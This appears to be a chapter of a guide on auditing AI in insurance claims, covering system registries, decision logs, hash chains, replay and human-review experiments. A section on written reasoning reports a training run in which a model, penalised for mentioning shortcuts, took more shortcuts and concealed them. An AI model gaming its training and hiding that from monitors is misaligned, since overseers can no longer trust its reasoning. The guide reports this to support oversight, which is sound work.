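An insurer could easily give the date of its last model test when someone asks about its last test of human review. A model test measures how often the AI is wrong, and it can be recent, thorough and independent without involving any reviewers. Here the last model test is listed as "14 September 2026" and the last test of human review as "none", so the head of claims can see that the firm has evidence about the software but no evidence about the people checking it.

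Filling in the log field also shows that the records are kept in two places. The vendor has the model's record and the insurer's own software has the reviewer's, so an auditor needs both, and needs a claim number that appears in each. It is better to discover this while filling in the form, because by the time of an audit the vendor may already have deleted its record.

Officials at the tax agency allowed registry entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, partly because they had lost staff. They preferred a partial entry to none. This rule is sensible for discovering tools, since someone who faces 22 fields may decide not to report a tool at all, but it is bad for a system that already affects customers. GAO suggested making key fields compulsory when staff first submit an entry. A firm could combine the two approaches by accepting a name and a contact for any newly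 discovered system, then setting a deadline of, say, 30 days for the rest.

### Assigning a risk tier and an owner

NAIC leaves the criteria for high risk to the insurer. A scheme with three tiers is enough for most firms:

- **High**: the system makes or recommends a decision about a particular customer's claim, loan, price or cover.
- **Medium**: the system changes what staff see about a customer, or the order in which they handle customers.
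- **Low**: the system does clerical work that might delay or confuse a customer but should not change the outcome.

A system's tier determines how much checking it needs. A high-tier system needs a log of every decision and a regular audit of its reviewers. For a medium-tier system, the firm can log the outputs and check once a year whether staff have started to treat them as recommendations. The fraud score described earlier would start in the medium tier and move to high once staff were refusing nearly every claim that scored above 80. A low-tier system may need only its registry entry.

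Firms should assign the tier as if no human review existed. NAIC asks for the risk before any controls, and human review is a control. An insurer that rates the claims system as medium because a person approves every denial is assuming that the review works. The lower tier could then exempt the system from the audit that would have tested that assumption.

Firms with many high-tier systems will need a way to rank them. They can use autonomy and reversibility, which NAIC asks insurers how they assess in Exhibit B. A wrong refusal to authorize surgery is harder to reverse than an underpaid repair bill, so it makes sense to audit the surgery system earlier, even if the repair system handles more cases.

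The owner should be a named person with the authority to change the system or switch it off. According to Mondaq, the FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. A vendor cannot fill this role because it has no authority over the firm's reviewers. A committee can approve a system, but it is hard to contact when the system starts denying valid claims. The entry should give the owner's job title as well as their name, so that responsibility passes to a successor when the owner leaves.

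The person who keeps the registry checks entries and chases late ones, but someone else submits them. If the head of claims both submitted and checked the entries for claims systems, nobody would question an omission.

### Setting the events that force an update

The tax agency requires the teams responsible for each AI use to confirm or update their entries at least once a year, and whenever a change, such as a new name, purpose, status or risk, makes an entry inaccurate. An annual check alone could leave an entry wrong for up to 12 months, but updates between checks depend on someone remembering that the entry exists.

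It is more reliable to attach the update to something that staff have to do anyway:

| Event | Who notices it | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| A new contract, or a renewal | Procurement | Developer, model type, access to the vendor's logs |
| A new model version or vendor feature | IT, or the vendor under its contract | Version, limitations, last model test |
| A new permission or data source for an agent | IT, when it grants access | Permissions, oversight level, tier |
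| Another team starts to use the system | That team's manager | A new entry for the new use case |
| A change in the number, workload or instructions of reviewers | The reviewers' manager | Reviewers, and the date of the next review test |
| An audit result, serious complaint or incident | The auditor or complaints team | Tier, limitations, last test of human review |
| Retirement | The owner | Status, end date, location of the old logs |

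The row on reviewers is easy to leave out because a change in reviewers doesn't change the AI. But if the insurer cuts its team from 20 reviewers to 12, each one handles about 833 cases a month instead of 500. Any earlier test of the review was done under the lighter workload, so it doesn't reflect current conditions.

The registry has to keep a dated copy of every old entry, including those for systems the firm has retired. A customer who complains in October about a decision from March needs an answer about the system's version, permissions and owner in March.

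### What audits of US government inventories found

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI for several years, and government auditors have checked the lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, some with no life cycle stage, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security was told about the problem, but the auditors still found gaps in its next inventory.

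The tax agency's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Much of this growth was real, since 84 of the 126 had begun within the previous three years. But 43 uses that began before August 2022 did not appear in the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later. Changes in the reporting rules explain some of these delays. One system, which looks for possible insider threats among users of the agency's computers, took from November 2022 to June 2025 to reach the inventory.

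GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the 126 entries. More than a quarter did not state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or life cycle stage. At least a tenth did not list every business unit involved. This omission is more serious for checking human review, because the missing unit may be the one whose staff act on the AI's output.

The auditors also found AI missing from the inventory, including ID.me and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. The staff responsible knew that the agency had an AI governance process but did not know that it covered AI from contractors. Investigators also worried about revealing sensitive methods to people outside law enforcement. An insurer's fraud team might raise the same objection. GAO's answer was to put a general description in the main inventory and keep the details in a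 separate, restricted one.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, Hansen reports. Officials said they had believed there was nothing to list, and also mentioned poor documentation and staff turnover. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommends that the agency set policies to make sure it reports its AI use.

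The agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loan programs, and an internal list from 2024 had 21 AI uses, according to FedScoop. Yet officials told auditors in an earlier review that the agency had never had any AI uses, MeriTalk reports. The loan tool prioritized applications for people to examine. Staff may easily overlook such a tool because a person still makes each decision, but it affects which applications get human attention.

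These agencies had a legal duty to keep a list and knew that auditors might check it. Most private firms have neither pressure, so there is little reason to expect their first attempts at a registry to be better. The auditors could name systems that were missing but did not estimate how many more nobody had found, so the audits do not provide a rate of omission.

### Estimating how many systems nobody has found

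A firm can estimate how complete its registry is with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 80% of the fish in the lake. For AI systems, the registry serves as the first catch and an independent search as the second.

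1. Fix the date, the scope and the unit of entry, so that both lists count the same things.
2. Give the search to someone who has not seen the registry and who will use different sources.
3. Match the two lists by hand, because one product may have several names.
4. Calculate the estimate.
5. Find out why each newly discovered system was missing.

Suppose the registry lists 80 systems, the search finds 50, and 40 are on both lists.

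| | In the registry | Not in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by the search** | 40 | 10 |
| **Not found by the search** | 40 | Unknown |

The registry contains 40 of the 50 systems that the search found, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the firm's systems, and it lists 80, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general:

Estimated total = (number in the registry × number found by the search) / number on both lists

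The estimated total here is (80 × 50) / 40 = 100 systems. The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different systems, so about 10 are on neither.

Chance alone makes this figure imprecise. Its standard error here is about 5, so the lists are consistent with any total from 90, the number already known, to nearly 110, and a firm should not report that exactly 10 systems are missing.

A more serious problem arises when both searches tend to miss the same kind of system. The calculation works only if being in the registry makes a system neither more nor less likely to turn up in the search. Suppose that the firm sorts the same systems into those it built and those it bought:

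| | In the registry | Found by the search | On both lists | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the firm | 54 | 40 | 36 | 60 | 2 |
| Bought from vendors | 26 | 10 | 4 | 65 | 33 |

The counts still add up to 80, 50 and 40, but the estimated total is now 125 instead of 100, with 35 systems on neither list instead of 10. Of the systems that the search found, the registry already contained 90% of those the firm had built (36 of 40) but only 40% of those it had bought (4 of 10). Because the search found mostly systems that the firm had built, the overall figure of 80% mainly measured how well the registry covers the firm's own software.

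Sorting the systems by type reduces the error but makes the estimates less precise. Only four bought systems appear on both lists, so one more match would lower the estimate for that row from 65 to 52, and one fewer would raise it to about 87. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear.

Sorting does not help with a type of system that neither search can detect. If reviewers use chatbots on their own phones, and both searches rely on company records, those chatbots add nothing to any cell of the table. The estimate would be 100 whether reviewers used 30 such chatbots or none. The second search should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first. A firm that built its registry by asking department heads could work back from customer outcomes to the systems that affected them, but it should still treat the resulting estimate as a minimum.

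Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the team misses five matches because the systems have different names on the two lists, the counted overlap falls from 40 to 35 and the estimated total rises to about 114. The estimate also rises if the searcher has seen the registry and looks mainly for systems missing from it. This is a good way to find those systems, but it makes the calculation invalid.

The estimate also counts every system equally. Ten missing systems might be ten tools that sort incoming mail, or nine of those and one that refuses claims. The 10 systems that the search found but the registry lacked are the best available evidence of what the still-missing systems do, though they are not a random sample of them. For each of the 10, the registry team should establish how many customers it affected and whether anyone kept a record of its decisions, because adding a system to the registry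 now will not recreate last year's log.

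## Logging each decision

A decision log works best as a series of events that software records as they happen and nobody changes afterwards. If the insurer kept one row per claim and overwrote it as the claim progressed, the row would show the claim's latest state but not the steps that led to it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argued for recording the whole decision process, including the people and procedures around the model.

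### The events in one claim

The earlier log entry for the kitchen floor claim was enough to retrace the decision. The fuller record below also covers what the reviewer had on screen and what happened after the denial. Each event includes the claim number, a decision number, the time, and the name of the person or program that recorded it. All details, including the 2027 dates, are fictional.

| Event | Field | Sample entry | Later question it answers |
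|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs, 24 Nov 2026, 09:14 | Documents | Claim form, policy wording 7, four photographs, plumber's invoice | What information did the AI receive? |
| | Extracted text | "Replaced split pipe under sink" | Did the software read the invoice correctly? |
| 2. Version, 09:14 | System and models | Household Claims Adviser 4.2; document model D-18; photograph model P-6 | Which other claims went through the same version? |
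| | Configuration | Prompt 31, settings file 12 | Did a change in the instructions cause the error? |
| | Replay | Vendor keeps both models until 30 June 2027 | Can anyone run the case again? |
| 3. AI output, 09:15 | Recommendation | Deny | What did the AI recommend? |
| | Stated reason | Slow leak, exclusion 4b | What reason did the AI give the reviewer? |
| 4. Screen, 10:32:05 | Layout and content | Screen version 9; recommendation and reason at the top; invoice behind a link | Could the reviewer have spotted the error without opening anything? |
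| 5. Reviewer's activity, 10:32–10:33 | Items opened | Photograph 1 for 14 seconds; invoice for 9 seconds | Did the reviewer open the evidence that contradicted the AI? |
| 6. Reviewer's action, 10:33:10 | Action | Accepted the output in event 3 | Did a person accept or override, and which output? |
| | Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 07; can override any recommendation | Who decided, and could they have decided otherwise? |
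| | Reviewer's reason | "Staining suggests gradual leak" | On what grounds did the reviewer decide? |
| 7. Final decision, 10:33:12 | Outcome and rule | Deny under exclusion 4b | Which decision took effect, and under which rule? |
| | Limits | This claim only; no finding of fraud | What may other staff and systems infer from it? |
| 8. Notice, 25 Nov 2026 | Letter | Exact copy, with instructions for appealing | What did the insurer tell the customer, and when? |
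| 9. Appeal, 12 Jan 2027 | Grounds and evidence | The pipe burst; no new documents | Did the customer supply anything new? |
| 10. Correction, 9 Feb 2027 | New decision | Pay $4,180; appeals handler 03 | What did the customer receive in the end? |
| | Reason for the change | First decision wrong on the original file | Was the decision wrong at the time, or did later evidence change it? |

The nine seconds in event 5 show that the reviewer opened the invoice, but not that they read it.

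No finished standard prescribes a list like this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

Some of the fields come from *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which starts from what a later reader needs to do with a decision record: explain the decision, know how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. The "limits" field, which is easy to forget, tells the reader how far to rely on the decision. Without it, a fraud team might treat the denial as a sign of dishonesty, when the insurer decided only that a leak had been slow.

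The reviewer should record the reason for each decision when making it. A reason written after the customer complains may be accurate, but nobody can tell whether the reviewer thought of it only afterwards. Brandes proposes an automatic check that flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

Automatic checks are much better at finding missing fields than useless ones. Brandes made 164 copies of three sample records, put one defect in each copy, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, whose defects included empty fields and rules that cited missing evidence. The defects were artificial, so the results don't show how often real records fail. A stricter check can reject an empty reason, but it would still accept "agree with AI" as the reason on every claim. It would also accept a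 false record with plausible entries in every field, so someone has to read a sample of the entries and compare them with other evidence.

### Recording the reviewer's action separately

To identify an override, the insurer has to compare the AI's recommendation with the reviewer's action. If the log holds only the AI's recommendation and the final decision, the insurer can miss an override. For example, if the AI recommends denial, the reviewer changes it to payment and a supervisor changes it back, the insurer would wrongly count the reviewer's action as an acceptance.

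Logging the review as a separate event also shows whether it happened in time. Under the UK test described earlier, a person must have influence over the decision before it applies. If the letter went out at 10:30 and the reviewer accepted the recommendation at 10:33, the review came too late to meet the test.

The event needs to identify the exact output that the reviewer accepted. If a new document arrives while the claim is open on the reviewer's screen, the system might produce a second recommendation, and acceptance of the first should not carry over to it.

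The insurer's claims software should record the event under the reviewer's own login, so that the AI system does not record its own approval. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional agent that emails documents for a firm. The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of one email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission covering it. The confirmation showed that someone using that account had clicked a button, but not that the firm had authorized the email. Neither record could show what the person understood.

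When a recommendation takes effect because nobody objected, the log should record an event such as "no objection by the deadline" rather than "accepted", which would imply that someone had looked at the claim.

### Storing the inputs as a snapshot

The insurer should store a copy of the inputs when it sends them to the AI, rather than a link to the claim file, because the file keeps changing. By the time of the appeal, the file might contain a second letter from the plumber and a newer version of the policy wording. An auditor who followed the link would judge the November decision on evidence that arrived later.

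That copy should include the inputs in the form the AI received them. The document model might work from text that another program extracted from a scan. If that program misread "split pipe" as "spilt pipe", the model received a vague note about spilled water, and the insurer needs to fix the extraction program. An auditor who saw only the original invoice would probably blame the model.

The log needs a separate record of what the reviewer saw on screen, because reviewers rarely see exactly what the AI received. The insurer can save the screen's version number and the text it displayed, so that it can rebuild the page later.

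Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. 120,000 claims a year at 8 megabytes each take up 960 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The insurer can store shared documents, such as the policy wording, once and put only the version number in each claim's record.

### Joining outcomes months later

The appeals team may use different software from the claims team, so both need to record the same identifying number for each decision. A claim number is not precise enough, because one claim can involve a denial, a partial payment and a later decision about repairs. If the firm prints the decision number on its letter to the customer, the customer will often quote it when appealing.

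The insurer logs the appeal and the correction as new events and keeps the original denial in the log. If staff changed "deny" to "pay" in the original entry, the log would show a correct decision and the insurer would have no record of the error.

The log needs a fixed set of options for recording why a decision changed. An insurer may pay after an appeal because its first decision was wrong, because the customer sent new evidence, or as a gesture of goodwill. Only the first reason means the AI or the reviewer made a mistake.

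The log may also show more appeals against older decisions because customers have had longer to file them. By the end of January, a customer who received a denial in July has had six months to appeal, and one who received a denial in late November has had two. To compare the two months fairly, the insurer should count only appeals that arrived within a set number of days of the denial, such as 60. It should also record when it last checked for appeals. Otherwise, an entry with no appeal could mean either that the customer accepted the decision or that nobody has matched the records yet.

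### Logging language models and agents

Systems built on language models use inputs that never appear in the claim file. The software combines the firm's instructions, the customer's documents and passages retrieved from policy manuals into a prompt, the text the model receives. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness assembles the prompt, runs tools and shortens earlier text when it grows too long, so it's the best place to log the following items.

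| Item | What to store | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model, and the template's version | A new instruction treats all undated damage as gradual |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, and the version of the manual | The search found the slow-leak exclusion but missed the burst-pipe clause |
| Shortened history | The text before and after shortening | The summary left out the plumber's invoice |
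| Tool calls | The tool, the exact values sent to it, the result and any error | A weather lookup used the wrong town |
| Permission | The rule or approval that allowed the action | The agent paid $900 under a rule limited to $300 |
| Model | The identifier that the vendor returned with the output | The vendor replaced the model without notice |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends versioning prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed them and when. A small edit to a prompt can change thousands of recommendations even when the model stays the same.

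An AI agent's log must include the exact values in each tool call. An entry that reads "payment tool used" doesn't show whether the agent paid $280 to the customer or $2,800 to someone else. Zhao and colleagues found this gap in a draft internet standard for AI agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as its recipient.

A complete record of an agent's work can be too long to use. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that even when every step is visible, a reader still has to work out which steps mattered for a particular conclusion. It helps if a claims log links the stated reason to the sources it cites, so that an auditor can go straight to exclusion 4b and the photograph of the stain.

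Vendors can change a model without changing the product's name, so the insurer should log the model identifier returned with each output. If the vendor supplies no reliable identifier, the insurer can run the same 50 old claims every week and look for a jump in the number of changed recommendations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, advises financial firms to secure logs and audit rights in their contracts with AI suppliers. The contract should also state how long an old model stays available.

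### Why a replay may differ

Replaying a case means running the stored inputs through the same version again, but a language model may still produce a different answer. Many systems choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, which ought to make its output repeatable.

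In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to how servers batch requests. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of its output may change as a result.

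Close decisions are the most likely to change when replayed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared repeated runs on several kinds of hardware and found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that longer outputs also tend to vary more, so a system that writes out long reasoning before making a recommendation may be harder to replay.

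Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab achieved exact replay with a language model by rewriting its calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. The model gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that their first version was considerably slower. An insurer that buys its AI from a vendor usually can't rewrite the calculations itself.

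A replay that recommends payment therefore does not prove that someone falsified the logged denial. The stored output is the evidence of what the reviewer received. Running many replays is more useful than running one. If 14 of 20 recommend denial and six recommend payment, the case was close, and a single run could have produced either recommendation.

Replaying an agent takes more care. Its tools may now return different information, so the replay should use the results stored in the log. The insurer must also disconnect the tools that act on the world, or the replay could pay the customer a second time.

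### Why written reasoning is not proof

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out something that changed the recommendation, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests when it doesn't work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't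 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

These figures show that a model's reasoning can become less informative while its behavior gets worse. Even at the start of the run, the model failed to mention about one in nine of its shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the figures are not an error rate for claims systems.

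The AI's stated reason for recommending denial of the kitchen floor claim was a slow leak, but the size of the claim or a phrase on the form might have influenced it more. To find out, the insurer can change one input at a time and run each version of the claim repeatedly. If the AI recommends denial equally often with and without the plumber's invoice, the invoice probably had little effect, even if much of the written reasoning is about it.

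The reasoning is still worth logging. According to a passage from the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that the text remains useful for detecting misbehavior. An insurer can ask its vendor whether it does the same. "Stated reason" is a more accurate name for the log field than "reason", and staff should test that text before presenting it to a customer as the explanation for a denial.

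### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone with access to the log could alter it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, 64 characters long with the common method SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data produces a different hash, and no one knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

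Hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, followed by the content of record *n*)

H is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, which is "GENESIS" in the software that Ojewale and colleagues published. The table shows four records from the kitchen floor claim, with made-up four-character hashes.

| Record | Content | Hash of the record before | Own hash | Own hash if record 2 changes |
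|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI recommends denial | GENESIS | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reviewer opens the invoice for 9 seconds | 7c1e | b940 | 25da |
| 3 | Reviewer accepts | b940 | e6f3 | 91b7 |
| 4 | Insurer sends the denial letter | e6f3 | 4d08 | c35a |

Suppose that a manager wants the review to look more thorough and changes "9 seconds" to "3 minutes".

1. If the manager changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 gets 25da. The log contains b940, so the two don't match.
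2. If the manager also replaces b940 with 25da in record 2, record 3 still gives b940 as the hash of the record before it.
3. If the manager recalculates records 3 and 4 as well, every link matches again. The chain now ends in c35a instead of 4d08.

The third attempt succeeds if the auditor has only the log, but fails if someone the manager can't influence received the hash 4d08 before the change. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a logging system for agents, because a person with full access can rewrite the whole database undetected unless an outside party holds the latest hash.

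The insurer could send that hash every evening to its external auditor or to a timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026) proposes regular checkpoints with timestamps from an outside service. The hash contains no readable customer information, so sending it creates little privacy risk. The interval matters because anyone with full access can still rewrite records made since the last checkpoint.

Each checkpoint should include the number of records in the log, because deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain in which every link still matches. For example, the simple chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype for assistants that view a user's screen, accepts a log with its end cut off, and even an empty log.

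Hash chains add little delay. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per event. In 2,000 random trials that altered records already in a sealed chain, the software detected every change, as the mathematics predicts.

The EU's AI Act does not expressly require tamper-proof logs. An ordinary log is still useful evidence when it agrees with the customer's letter and the bank's records. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a product for signing logs, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed. But a chain makes it much harder to dispute details that appear nowhere else, such as how long the reviewer had the invoice open.

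### Finding decisions that nobody logged

A hash chain protects only the records entered in it, so it can't show that a decision was never logged. Zhao and colleagues report an experiment in which other researchers omitted or fabricated 28 events in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The insurer can find missing entries by comparing its log with a record from another source. If its mailing contractor delivered 10,000 decision letters in a month and the log has 9,940 final decisions, the insurer has 60 letters to explain.

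That figure is only a net difference. When staff match the decision numbers one by one, they find 9,925 pairs, 75 letters without a log entry and 15 log entries without a letter, which leaves 90 items to explain. If there had been 75 unmatched letters and 75 unmatched log entries, the totals would have been equal, and staff who compared only the totals would have found no discrepancy.

| Mismatch | Number | Explanation | What the insurer does |
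|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, no log entry | 31 | The unregistered program closed claims with incomplete paperwork | Registers the program, starts a log and checks the 31 closures |
| Letter, no log entry | 22 | Second copies of letters about logged decisions | Gives each copy the original decision number |
| Letter, no log entry | 14 | The logging service failed for two hours | Recovers what it can and marks the entries as late |
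| Letter, no log entry | 8 | Unknown | Investigates each claim |
| Log entry, no letter | 9 | The letters failed to print | Informs the customers |
| Log entry, no letter | 6 | The customers withdrew their claims | Adds the withdrawals to the log |

Excluding the 22 duplicates, up to 53 decisions are missing from the log, or about half a percent of the month's decisions. The missing decisions are unrepresentative, since all 31 claims that the program closed ended badly for the customer and no reviewer saw any of them.

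The insurer has no record that a reviewer approved the 14 decisions made during the failure, but it can't conclude that none did. Zhao and colleagues would call the question "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate fault. Staff may recover some details from other systems, but they should enter them with the date of entry and a note of the source. Backdated entries would make the log look complete and destroy the evidence of the failure.

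If the claims software produced both the log and the list of letters, one fault could remove a decision from both, and the comparison would miss it. The mailing contractor's delivery list is a better second record because the claims team does not write it. For approved claims, the bank's payment records can also work.

An insurer can't use letters to find claims on which it never wrote to the customer. To find those, it can go through the claims it received and check that each was decided, was withdrawn or is still open. Claims that stay open for months without any event need a closer look, since a forgotten claim may feel much like a denial to the customer.

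### Balancing retention and detail against privacy

A detailed log helps auditors and customers, but it also stores medical notes, bank details and photographs of people's homes. EU and UK data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Even for the systems it covers, the six-month legal minimum described earlier therefore does not justify keeping everything indefinitely.

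Different parts of the record can have different retention periods. The following periods are illustrative and would need a legal check in each country.

| Part of the record | Retention period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, versions, reviewer's action and letter | Until the deadline for legal claims has passed | The customer may sue or complain |
| Snapshot of the inputs | The same as the claim file | An auditor or court may need to decide the case again |
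| Full prompts, retrieved passages and tool results | 18 months | They must outlast the audit of that year's decisions |
| Times at which the reviewer opened documents | 12 months, then totals only | They contain detailed information about staff |
| Hashes and checkpoints | As long as any record they protect | Without them, nobody can verify the chain |

If the January audit of the previous year's decisions takes until the end of March, the oldest prompts will be 15 months old when it finishes, so keeping prompts for 18 months leaves a three-month margin.

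A written retention policy does not guarantee that the records exist. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on assessments of about a dozen organizations and finds that firms often can't prove that their policy covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A simple test is to pick ten decisions from 11 months ago and ask for the complete record of each.

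Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the links, so Kodathala stores personal data in encrypted form and erases only that content when required, keeping the row and its hash. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the customer's details.

A hash of a date of birth conceals very little, because anyone can hash the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and look for a match. The software should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, keep that value secret and erase it along with the data. A regulator might still treat what remains as personal data if the firm can connect it to a customer, so the legal team should approve the method first.

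The log is also an attractive target for thieves because it gathers documents that might otherwise sit in several systems. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. Most staff could then see that the AI received an invoice, but only auditors and appeals handlers could open it. The insurer should also log that access.

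Reviewers' privacy is also at stake. Event 5 in the sample record is detailed enough for a manager to rank staff by speed or question every pause. Staff may respond by changing the record instead of the work. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their targets before an audit and changed it back afterwards. A log that keeps every change as a new event would show both sets of changes.

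Of the 58 survey respondents who saw changes in their organization, 50 called them positive. But the survey covered many kinds of record-keeping and relied on self-reports, so it does not measure how claims reviewers would behave. A clear risk for human review is that if the insurer pays reviewers a bonus for opening every document, they will open them all whether or not they read any.

The insurer can reduce that risk by recording activity only inside the claim screen, without webcams or general keystroke tracking. It should tell reviewers what it records and why. Managers can receive figures for the whole team, while the audit team holds the key that connects "reviewer 07" to a name and uses it only to investigate a particular decision or arrange training.

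## How well human reviewers catch AI errors in experiments

The log for the kitchen floor claim shows that the reviewer opened the plumber's invoice and still accepted the AI's mistake, but not how often reviewers do this. Experiments can measure how often people miss errors because researchers know the right answer to every case in advance. In the largest experiment described here, participants caught 82% of one kind of AI error and only 31% of another. Other experiments found that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, and that recruiters and bankers did not stop an AI from discriminating. None of the experiments tested claims staff.

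### Automation bias and other reasons for accepting an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. If a system is right 96% of the time, a reviewer can reasonably spend less time on a simple claim than they would without it, so relying on an AI is not a mistake in itself. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject an AI's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

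A reviewer can also accept an error for reasons other than trusting the AI too much. The table gives four possible explanations for the kitchen floor denial, each with a change that might have prevented it.

| Explanation | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer saw "deny" and gave the invoice too little thought | Deciding before seeing the recommendation |
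| Lack of time | The reviewer had a long queue and could not read the file properly | A smaller caseload |
| Lack of information | The reviewer did not know that a split pipe counts as a burst pipe | Training, or a clearer guide to the policy |
| Lack of authority | The reviewer saw the mistake, but a manager had discouraged overrides | Real permission to override |

If auditors attribute every AI error that reviewers accept to automation bias, the firm will choose the wrong remedy, because a course on automation bias doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read the file.

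To show that automation bias is the cause, the firm needs to know how often similar reviewers make the same mistake when they can't see the AI's recommendation. If those reviewers would deny the kitchen floor claim just as often, the recommendation made no difference.

To judge whether an AI misled a reviewer, the firm also needs an agreed right answer, which may not exist when the question is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that human overseers under the EU's AI Act must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

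### Checking an AI's figures in emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and all lived in the United States. Each saw ten tables of emissions data. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they marked as correct or incorrect. (Scopes are categories of emissions, and Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.)

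There was no working AI. The researchers wrote its answers themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work, and experts had already established the right figures. The researchers varied three things at random, which produced eight groups:

- The AI's first three answers were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the right one or did not.
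- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone, counted towards the results. The AI was wrong on four of them. The researchers measured how often participants accepted a wrong figure (100% minus the catch rate) and how often they rejected a correct one (the false override rate). Participants only had to flag an error to catch it, which is easier than replacing it with the right decision.

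The kind of error made the largest difference:

| What participants had to recognize | Share who judged the figure correctly |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or scope, with the right one elsewhere in the table | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules in the instructions | 31% |
| A correct figure that required specialist knowledge to confirm | 21% |

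The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants who missed the third kind of error had the information but did not apply it properly. The kitchen floor error is similar because the reviewer had to connect a split pipe with the policy's rule on burst pipes. If an audit reports only an average catch rate, good results on typing mistakes can hide poor results on errors like this one.

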